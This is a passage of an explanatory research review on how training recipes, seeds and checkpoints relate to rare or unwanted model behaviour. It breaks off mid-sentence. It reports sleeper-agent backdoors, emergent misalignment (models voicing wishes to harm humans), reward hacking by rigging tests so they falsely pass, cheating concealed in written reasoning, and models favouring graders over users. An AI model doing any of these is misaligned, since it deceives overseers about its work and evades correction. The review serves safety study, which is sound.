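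Much of the recent effort has gone into the base case, random networks that haven't been trained. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimates for these networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the contest moved from 8-layer to 32-layer networks in June and offers more than $150,000 in prizes. ARC's methods are known to be weak on deep networks, so a good entry would be a real advance, though the contest uses only untrained networks.

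## Whether the same training leads to the same behaviour on rare inputs

An account of training may not determine how a model behaves on inputs that the training data barely covered. A complete record of every update would determine it, because the record ends with the finished weights. It is harder to say whether a recipe explanation, which cites only the data, objective and architecture, would also determine it.

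Researchers can test a recipe explanation by training a model many times and changing only the random seed. If every run treats a rare input the same way, the recipe probably determines that behaviour. If the runs differ, even someone who understands the recipe perfectly can't use it to predict what a particular model will do.

### A hundred models with nearly the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same examples, so the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

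On ordinary test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tried pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the variation was in one of the test's six main categories, in which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

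Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the source of the difference in the loss landscape. They took two of these models, with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and measured the loss on ordinary pairs at points along the straight line between them. The height of the barrier between the models is

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

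If $B$ is near zero, the two models lie in the same basin, a region of low loss that can be crossed without the loss rising, and if $B$ is large, they lie in separate basins. The team grouped the models using the highest barrier on any stretch of the line and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by basin as essentially equivalent to dividing them by performance on the trick pairs. Models that Juneja and colleagues trained to recognise duplicate questions also fell into two basins.

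Saphra, who worked on the study, explains in The Gradient that the team used checkpoints to rule out the possibility that one cluster just contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Some models near the edge of the worse cluster moved to the better one, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued. Juneja and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore tell early in a run which strategy a model will end up with. This is a good reason to monitor training, but it doesn't support explaining a model by its recipe, because the same recipe produced both clusters.

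The ordinary test gave some information, since scores on it also differed significantly between the two clusters. But all the scores fell within 1.2 percentage points of one another, and a developer with only one model would have had nothing to compare its score with.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Seeds can also determine whether a model acquires an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. One-layer models never learned to handle the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could mistake this gradual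 rise for a sudden jump in ability at a particular size.

Training large language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so the team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training it on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When 5% of the data was multiple-choice questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the right format. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. When multiple-choice questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

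With the 10% mixture, the models' loss on the questions split into two groups, but their training loss formed a single smooth peak. Nobody could have told from the training loss which models had learned to answer. The split disappeared in a model three times the size, so scale can remove this kind of randomness for a given ability. The randomness may reappear for harder abilities that the larger model can only just learn.

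In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "the dog that can bark will eat" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, here "can". The question examples in training fit both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. Even when all of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, some of the 80 runs learned the wrong one.

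### Two rules that fit the same data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 270 very small transformers, each with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, trained to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data was consistent with two rules, and the paper examined which one the models followed. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to match it.

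| Sequence | In the training data? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `(()(` | Yes | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(` | No | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))((` | No | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The team trained 15 models with each of 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary sequences. On 1,000 sequences where the rules disagree, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Some of this variation came from the settings, especially depth and weight decay. But even with identical settings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could change the score by more than 90 percentage points.

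Eighteen models, all one-layer and trained without weight decay, judged the unfamiliar sequences by the first bracket alone. None of them could have been using this shortcut on ordinary sequences, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Other one-layer models seem to have passed through a similar phase before settling on the counting rule, which suggests that the shortcut is a leftover from early training. This small case of anomalous behaviour supports Saphra's argument about vestiges, since the checkpoints suggest where the odd mechanism came from. But knowing how a model was trained still gives only a probability that it will use the shortcut, since 12 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay did not end up with it.

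Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model had learned by looking inside it. At the end of a sequence, some attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. The team looked for these heads using only ordinary sequences. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% judged most of the unfamiliar sequences by the nesting rule. The heads were present in 68% of all the models that followed the nesting rule on most of those sequences. In 79 models that turned statements into questions, a similar sign correctly predicted the rule 76% of the time and identified 85% of the models that learned the correct one.

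Some of these heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule without helping it do so. When the researchers made a model's attention uniform, so that the heads could no longer single out any position, models with one type of head followed the rule less often, but models with another type followed it more often, so the second type had been interfering with it. The kind of explanation ARC wants would have to describe the actual computation, whereas this method needed only a reliable sign of the behaviour. The researchers also had to train many similar models and observe them on unfamiliar sequences to learn that the sign was reliable.

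### Why averages miss rare inputs

A short calculation shows why such differences can go unnoticed. Suppose that one input in a million is of a certain type, and that a model's loss on it is 10 when it should be 2. The model gives the right token a probability of about 0.005% instead of 14%, which is a drastic failure. The average loss rises by

$$10^{-6}\times(10-2) = 0.000008$$

Ordinary differences between seeds are far larger than the effect of the failure. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of five models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082, about a thousand times the effect. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), five seeds of a smaller model trained on more text gave a standard deviation of 0.0027, more than 300 times the effect. The variation can be smaller. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a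 model with 1.5 billion weights on three separate samples of text, and in the most stable setting the standard deviation was 0.0002, about 26 times the effect.

Averaging over enough runs would reveal a difference this small, but the number of runs needed is impractical. Because the standard deviation is 0.0027, researchers comparing two recipes would have to train more than 200,000 models with each to reduce the standard error to 0.000008.

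The calculation may also help explain why models trained from different seeds behave differently on rare inputs. Correcting the failure would lower the average loss by only 0.000008, so training puts very little pressure on the weights to correct it. If the input never occurs in training, there is no direct pressure, and the model's behaviour on it depends on whichever rule the model happened to learn for other inputs.

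Testers can look for individual failures instead of relying on the average. If they draw $n$ inputs at random, the probability of seeing at least one of a type that occurs once in a million inputs is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$. Reaching 95% takes about three million inputs, or about three billion for a type that occurs once in a billion. Someone also has to recognise the failure when it appears.

Inputs that are rare in testing can become common later. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Almost no test input today would lead it to that conclusion, but almost every input in 2032 would. Testers could forge documents from the future, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise it was being tested.

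When testers know what kind of failure they are looking for, they can improve on random sampling. In importance sampling, they draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the failure more common, then correct for the change:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure on } x\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution. If $q$ makes an input 10,000 times as common, a failure on that input counts for only one ten-thousandth as much. Hilton and his colleagues compared this method, importance sampling, with others on transformers with one to four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model's top prediction was a particular token, such as "tree", which happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling gave the best estimates,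 ahead of a method that used the model's final hidden layer, and random sampling was among the worst. (ARC has since turned to mechanistic estimators.) Testing a model from outside can therefore be much more powerful than one would expect from the figure of three million, but only for a failure that someone has already defined.

### Implanted behaviours

Natural failures of this kind are hard to find and study, so researchers create their own by training model organisms, which are models with some unusual behaviour, often one that appears only in certain contexts. The researchers know what the behaviour is and how it got there, so they can check what others are able to discover.

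The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, their models behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the input, and this hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. Sometimes training against the behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers better. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) implanted useful conditional behaviours, which often survived further training on similar data but could weaken when the new data was very different. Even a complete account of a model's safety training can therefore mislead a developer about how the model will respond to a trigger if it leaves out earlier training.

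#### The same behaviour from different training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked whether the way researchers implant a behaviour affects how easily others can find it. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military, or believing false facts about baking cakes. They fine-tuned models on conversations that demonstrated the quirk, on documents that described or implied it, or on pairs of answers where the preferred one showed it, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. In a seventh method, they worked the quirk into the preference data the model's original developers had used, so that the model acquired it during its normal training.

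A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the right context. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the seventh method's version. In unrelated contexts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

The team then tried four tools for examining a model's internals. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically, and the quirks that models had acquired during normal training were usually among the hardest to find. The team also made 96 more models by training fresh models on answers from a model that either already had a quirk or had been instructed to show one. Using the oracle, investigators identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original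 models trained to have it, but only 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their answers. When the original had learned from pairs of answers, the rate for models trained on its answers was 5.6%.

This result is evidence for both sides. The researchers could not have predicted from the models' matched behaviour how visible the quirks would be in their internals, but the training method made a large difference, so training history is informative about a model's internals. The effect was hard to generalise because the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes from one base model to another. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide quirks, made them harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

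The seed mattered much less than it had in the experiments with brackets and sentence pairs. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-baking models with the data in two other orders, both the behaviour and the tools' success were nearly the same. They tested only this quirk, which was hard to find in any version. The seed may have mattered less because the training data contains many examples of an implanted behaviour, even one that is rare in use, so every run learns it. In the other experiments, the data allowed more than one rule, and the seed helped to decide between them. A training recipe is therefore a better guide to rare behaviour that the data teaches directly than to behaviour that the data does not determine.

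#### Damage from implanting a behaviour

Part of the effect of the training method may come from accidental damage. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and 80 from another collection, whose models followed a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions. The models in the second collection made the right decisions, but in general conversation they scored 85.7% as well as the model they came from. Versions retrained on pairs of answers recovered much of the lost quality.

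They also used the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make most likely. Across the 19 models, it revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool could therefore fail on a model organism because the training damaged the model rather than because the behaviour was well hidden. The correlation comes from few models and doesn't establish the cause, but it is another reason not to judge a tool by only one way of implanting a behaviour.

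The same caution applies to the tests of mechanistic anomaly detectors, which also used implanted behaviours. The detectors might have quite different success rates on a behaviour that developed during ordinary training.

### Predicting the spread

Proponents of a science of training can answer both the seed experiments and the objection that training is too random by saying that a theory could predict how often each outcome occurs without predicting any single run. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study variation between seeds systematically, because otherwise they can't tell whether a phenomenon is general or an accident of one run.

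Some studies have already repeated training many times to measure how much the results vary. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) used 20 seeds per setting to estimate how often bad data makes a training run break down, and found that breakdowns were more common with larger models and noisier data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but most of this came from using a limited number of test questions. The estimated real variation between runs was only 0.21 points for the smaller model, compared with 2.08 points for the larger one.

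Zhao and colleagues also show that the spread across runs changes in an orderly way with model size and data. They recommend predicting both how likely a run is to acquire an ability and how well the successful runs will perform. If this works for large models, it would be a real achievement for explaining models by how they were trained.

Biderman and colleagues also connect the experiments on seeds by proposing that the clusters of behaviour near an ability's threshold correspond to separate basins and different internal mechanisms. This is plausible, but no single experiment has shown all of it. The evidence for basins comes from fine-tuned BERT models, and the evidence about internal mechanisms comes mainly from tiny models that classify brackets.

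Measuring the spread also takes many runs. If 20 runs show no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a fault. No developer will train a frontier model 300 times, so the estimate would have to come from smaller models, but Zhao and colleagues found that the spread can change greatly with model size.

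### What the spread says about one model

As with data attribution, an answer about the average run is more useful for planning the next model than for judging a finished one. If one training recipe produces a dangerous shortcut in 30% of runs and another in 2%, a developer should choose the second. But learning more about the recipe will not reveal whether the resulting model contains the shortcut.

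The problem applies to safety training too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) concerns models that share the same training but fail on different adversarial prompts. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a weakness found in one run will appear in another. Repeating the run with the same seed may not help either. The paper cites work in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because of small differences in how hardware carries out calculations.

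To learn about the individual model, the developer has to examine something specific to it, such as its outputs, weights or checkpoints. Li and colleagues combine the two kinds of knowledge well. They use the spread to see which outcomes are possible, and an internal sign to judge which one a particular model is likely to have reached.

### An experiment to settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement with a larger version of the experiment by Li and colleagues. They would train several hundred language models on data that left some rules undetermined, using the same recipe and changing only the seed. Someone outside the project would choose rare inputs in advance and keep them secret. Forecasters would then predict how each held-out model would respond to those inputs.

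Some forecasters would receive only the recipe and the results from the other models. A second group would also receive the held-out models' finished weights, and a third would receive all of this plus the checkpoints. No forecaster would be allowed to run a held-out model on the secret inputs.

The recipe alone sets a limit on accuracy. Suppose that 70% of runs follow one rule and 30% follow another. The best forecast from the recipe is 70% for every model, which gives an average loss of

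$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

Forecasters with the weights could do better only if they found a difference between individual models. If they consistently scored well below 0.61, researchers could learn something about rare behaviour from a finished model that they can't learn from its recipe. If the forecasters with checkpoints did better still, this would support watching training in order to explain the result. If nobody beat 0.61, the recipe would be the best available guide, even though the weights determine the behaviour.

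Li and colleagues have already shown, on a small scale, that internal signs improve on predictions from a model's settings alone. Their models took only about 25 hours to train on one powerful chip, so experiments with somewhat larger models should be feasible. They should include behaviours that nobody has implanted or described to the forecasters, because someone checking a new model for unknown dangers doesn't know where to look, as a forecaster does when told that the question is about nested brackets.

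## Whether unwanted behaviour shows in summaries while it is emerging

During a training run, developers watch a few summary measures, usually the average loss, scores on some standard tests and, in reinforcement learning, the average reward. If an unwanted behaviour changed these measures as it formed, developers could stop the run or alter the data, and a history of training based on the measures would show its effect.

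A developer might miss emerging unwanted behaviour for three reasons. The measure may average the change away, the change may be in a property that nobody thought to measure, or the developer may save checkpoints so rarely that the whole change falls between two of them. These problems need different remedies, because neither finer averages nor more frequent checkpoints will help a developer who is measuring the wrong property.

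### How an average hides sudden changes

Suppose a model learns a hundred skills, each of which matters for a different 1% of its text. It learns each skill suddenly, and the loss on that part of the text drops by one unit. If the model has learned $K(t)$ skills by step $t$, the average loss is

$$L(t) = L(0) - \frac{K(t)}{100}$$

If the model learned all the skills at once, the average would fall by 1 in a single step. If it learns them at even intervals over 100,000 steps, the average falls by 0.01 every 1,000 steps. On a graph of the whole run, these abrupt drops look like a smooth slope.

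An average can also hide a decline in one skill. If 99 skills improve by one unit and one gets worse by one unit, the average improves by 0.98 units instead of 1, which looks like slightly slower progress.

Other measures hide gradual change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, follow a common rule for counting misaligned answers, those that conflict with what people want from the model. A second language model scores each answer's alignment out of 100, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. Under this rule, every answer could fall from 90 to 35 while the misalignment rate stayed at zero. A further fall of six points would then raise the rate to 100%. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly rose smoothly when measured on a continuous score.

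### Splitting up the loss

Researchers can undo some of this averaging. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. They first recorded the loss on each token separately, but predicting a single token can depend on several skills. To get the tens digit of 57 + 68, for example, a model must add 5 and 6 and carry the 1 from the units.

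They therefore split each token's change in loss again, according to the direction in which the weights had moved. For a token $x$ and a set of perpendicular directions $b$, the change between two checkpoints is approximately

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b} \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Each term multiplies how steeply the token's loss slopes along a direction by how far the weights moved along it. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along direction $b_1$, where the slope is −3, and by 0.2 along $b_2$, where the slope is +1.5. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.3. The token's loss doesn't change at all, even though training has done two substantial things to it. (The full method adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice.)

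To choose the directions, the team went through the checkpoints at regular intervals and found the direction in which the average loss curved most steeply, excluding directions they already had. They kept those along which the average loss fell over the whole run. For each direction, they added up each token's contributions over time to get a curve, then used an algorithm to group tokens with similarly shaped curves.

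The method was tested on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The table shows how well different ways of splitting the loss recovered the skill of carrying. A late change is one that began after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out.

| What the team grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a sudden late change |
|---|---|---|
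| Each token's loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Each token's loss, split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Each token's loss, split by chosen directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A carry reaches the tens or hundreds digit in about half of all sums, so a group with 51.4% carries is hardly better than a random selection. Plain loss curves separated the digits by position, but only the split by direction isolated carrying. This is good evidence that averaging can conceal a change, because the skill showed up in the same run and the same test sums once the team divided the loss more finely.

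However, the demonstration partly relied on prior knowledge. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the grouping algorithm's settings and the type of direction based on what worked best on arithmetic, where they already knew there was carrying to find. A sudden change along one direction also may not suddenly change what the model does, because movement along other directions may cancel it, as in the example with $b_1$ and $b_2$.

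The team then applied the method to a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its curve mirrored the curve for similar-looking phrases that serve other purposes, such as continuing a list.

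Both experiments looked at skills that the developers wanted. The method lacks several things that a safety monitor would need. For each direction, the team discarded the tokens whose loss rose, which were more than half of the tokens in the English model. This is sensible when looking for skills, but the places where a model gets worse may be what a monitor should examine. Labels based on parts of speech would also fail to identify deception.

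The method also splits the loss only on text that someone has collected, so it would miss an unwanted behaviour that no passage in the sample calls for. The team measured the English model every 200 steps, which it says may be infeasible for much larger models. With fewer checkpoints, the curves would contain less information for grouping the tokens.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known unwanted change that nobody trained for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples did not discuss harming people or the goals of AI. But when the researchers asked open questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill humans or a wish to take over the world.

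The control model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did the one fine-tuned on examples where users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which also depended on the assistant slipping the flaws into code for users who had not asked for them.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. As with the number lists in subliminal learning, few people would have predicted the misalignment from a description of the data.

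#### When the change occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and examined the open models at checkpoints during training. They wrote 240 sentence beginnings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had each model complete each one three times. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, they also trained a secure-code version of each model, and counted only a significant difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment.

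GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, did so with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. There are therefore seven runs of open models in which to look for the moment of change.

In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40, then widened sharply. By step 8, the model had acquired 93.3% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code. Across the seven runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment, with a range of 75% to 100%.

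A developer who tracked only the model's score on its task would have seen the curve level off and could have concluded that nothing more was happening. The task score did not show the change because it measured the wrong property, not because it was an average. The alignment score was also an average, over hundreds of completions, and it showed the change clearly.

The same runs show why the spacing of checkpoints matters. Fine-tuning took only about 40 steps, so a developer who saved a checkpoint every 50 steps would have had just the final, misaligned model. Users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could not get intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein had to try a much lower learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

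The paper concludes that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early, and in five of the seven runs the model lost less than 10% of the skill by doing so. But a checkpoint with no significant difference in alignment may still have a small one. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was no worse than its secure-code counterpart. So part of the change in Qwen had probably happened before it showed in the ordinary alignment score.

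The timing also depends on the data. When the team trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, at 38.6% progress on average, compared with 93% for code. No model learned 90% of the medical task and stayed aligned. Task learning and misalignment were so closely linked with this data that a developer could have used one as a rough guide to the other, though a developer who knows the training data is reckless medical advice has less need of a warning.

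#### Whether the loss shows it

Training loss gives some indication of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful or flawed advice and compared their training loss with their scores for alignment and harmlessness. In most cases, lower loss went with more misalignment.

They then fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. The correlation between the loss and the alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions. They looked for runs that learned the financial advice just as well but stayed better aligned, and with more than 200 questions they found differences of only 2 to 5 points out of 100.

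This is the best evidence that a plain summary can track an unwanted behaviour. Once someone has measured how loss relates to misalignment for a particular model and dataset, the loss gives a fair estimate of how misaligned another run will be. But the loss also falls when a model learns from good advice, so a falling loss alone shows only that the model is learning. A developer who did not already suspect the data would have no reason to treat it as a warning.

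The content of the data is also an imperfect guide to whether training on it will cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from a chemistry forum, one of the highest-voted answers and one of the lowest-voted. Training on either led to some broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers led to more.

#### Whether internal signs mark the change

Earlier researchers had reported a sharp turn in a model's weights at about the time it became misaligned. They had used LoRA with a correction so simple that a few vectors describe it. If $v_t$ is such a vector at step $t$, the measure of turning is

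$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction completely.

Rao and colleagues tested whether this sign was reliable by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though the model quickly stopped giving misaligned answers once the safe advice began. Gradient size was no better a signal. A developer relying on either sign would have missed a change in behaviour.

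Their behavioural results were also misleading at first. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and afterwards it resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned a second time. Much of the apparent recovery had come from the superficial difference in length. The study used one model and mainly one subject, so it does not show that internal signs never work, but it is a good reason to test such a sign more than once before relying on it.

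*BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented training from changing certain internal features associated with emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with further passes, even though the constraints were still in place. It may have returned through other features. If so, a developer who monitored only the known features could have missed it.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

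In reinforcement learning, an unwanted behaviour can raise the average reward, which is the main summary measure. This happens, for example, when a model learns to get high scores by cheating.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its training tasks. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat creates an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. Another ends the program before the tests run, with a code that signals success. The third alters the testing software so that it reports a pass.

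When the model learned to cheat, its scores on unrelated tests of misalignment rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to behave badly on those tests. In this run, the rate of cheating would have been an excellent warning sign of the broader change, but the researchers could track it because they had introduced the cheats themselves. The reward would not have been a useful warning sign, since it also rises when a model gets better at programming.

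#### A replication with open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open-weight models. The models usually learned to cheat but became misaligned much less consistently. The team compared them with models trained identically on tasks where the cheats did not work. This control was valuable because one of the comparison models also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

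Averaging also hid how badly one small model, Olmo-7B, behaved in one kind of situation. Its misalignment rate averaged 12.8% over six evaluations, which suggests mild misalignment in general, but the rate was 65% on an evaluation called "Frame Colleague" and only 2.5% on the questions from Betley and colleagues.

In two of the four models, the extra documents about cheating increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, and so before the cheating started. Anthropic had not found this in its own model. For all but one of their runs, Golechha and colleagues report misalignment only at a checkpoint they picked just after cheating had peaked. In those runs, the evaluated checkpoints are too far apart to determine when misalignment appeared.

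Reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also fail to reveal cheating. In some runs, the team added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common way to keep training stable. With a strong penalty, Olmo-32B learned to cheat while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem.

#### A warning before the cheating

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a similar run much more closely in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with the same three loopholes. They also ran a complete set of tests, which measured real success but had no effect on training.

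The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Because the reward was based on the incomplete tests, a developer watching it would have seen the model improve while it was getting worse at programming. The reward did not reveal the cheating, even though cheating eventually accounted for about 65% of the model's solutions.

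The team looked for an earlier sign by questioning the model at each checkpoint about a fixed set of cheating solutions. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and what loophole it used. Two other models scored the replies, and the warning score was the share of solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

This score passed 0.35 around step 124, some 40 steps before the model was cheating on a quarter of problems. It also rose about 45 steps before misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues became more common. The score helped predict later cheating even when the model was hardly cheating. Checkpoints with a high score and a cheating rate below 5% were followed 20 steps later by a rate of 37%, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had a low score but already cheated 15% to 30% of the time.

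In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took the model at step 180 and began rewarding it for passing the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning score hardly changed. When they brought back the incomplete tests 80 steps later, the model took only 22 steps to reach cheating on a quarter of problems, compared with 164 the first time. During those 80 steps, the cheating rate would have wrongly suggested that training had removed the problem.

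These results are strong evidence that developers can anticipate some unwanted behaviour if they measure the right thing, but it is hard to know what to measure. The team wrote questions about loopholes it had deliberately left in the tests, which a developer could not do for an unknown loophole. The score also measures whether a model can recognise a loophole, which a skilled and honest programmer can do too. It worked as a warning here because training rewarded the model for exploiting the loopholes it recognised.

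Developers with large testing programmes can face the same difficulty. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise whose faulty set-up makes it impossible to solve by permitted actions. The audits examined pre-release models rather than checkpoints, but they appear to have missed the behaviour because the earlier tests did not target it.

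### Reward-seeking across checkpoints

Some properties have no effect on ordinary scores because different motives can lead to the same answer. A model that tries to help its users and a model that tries to please its grader will both write working code if the grader rewards working code. The second motive could become much stronger during training without changing the reward, the loss or the result of any standard test.

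In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then examined which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader.

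The versions compared came from the same run and differed in how much of its training they had received. This is a good design because separate models might differ for other reasons, such as their data or architecture. The results therefore suggest that the training itself strengthened the tendency, but one run does not show how much the effect would vary in others.

The case is a particularly clear example of a property that nobody would see without deciding to measure it. A finer breakdown of the reward would not have helped, because both motives would have earned the same reward on each ordinary task. More checkpoints would narrow down when the tendency grew, but only for someone who already had the test. Running the test takes more work than reading a curve, because researchers have to teach the conflicting beliefs to every version of the model they want to compare.

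### Predicting changes of character

Researchers have had some success in predicting unwanted changes when they can name the trait in advance. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed a method for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They have a model answer questions under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations $h$ in the two cases:

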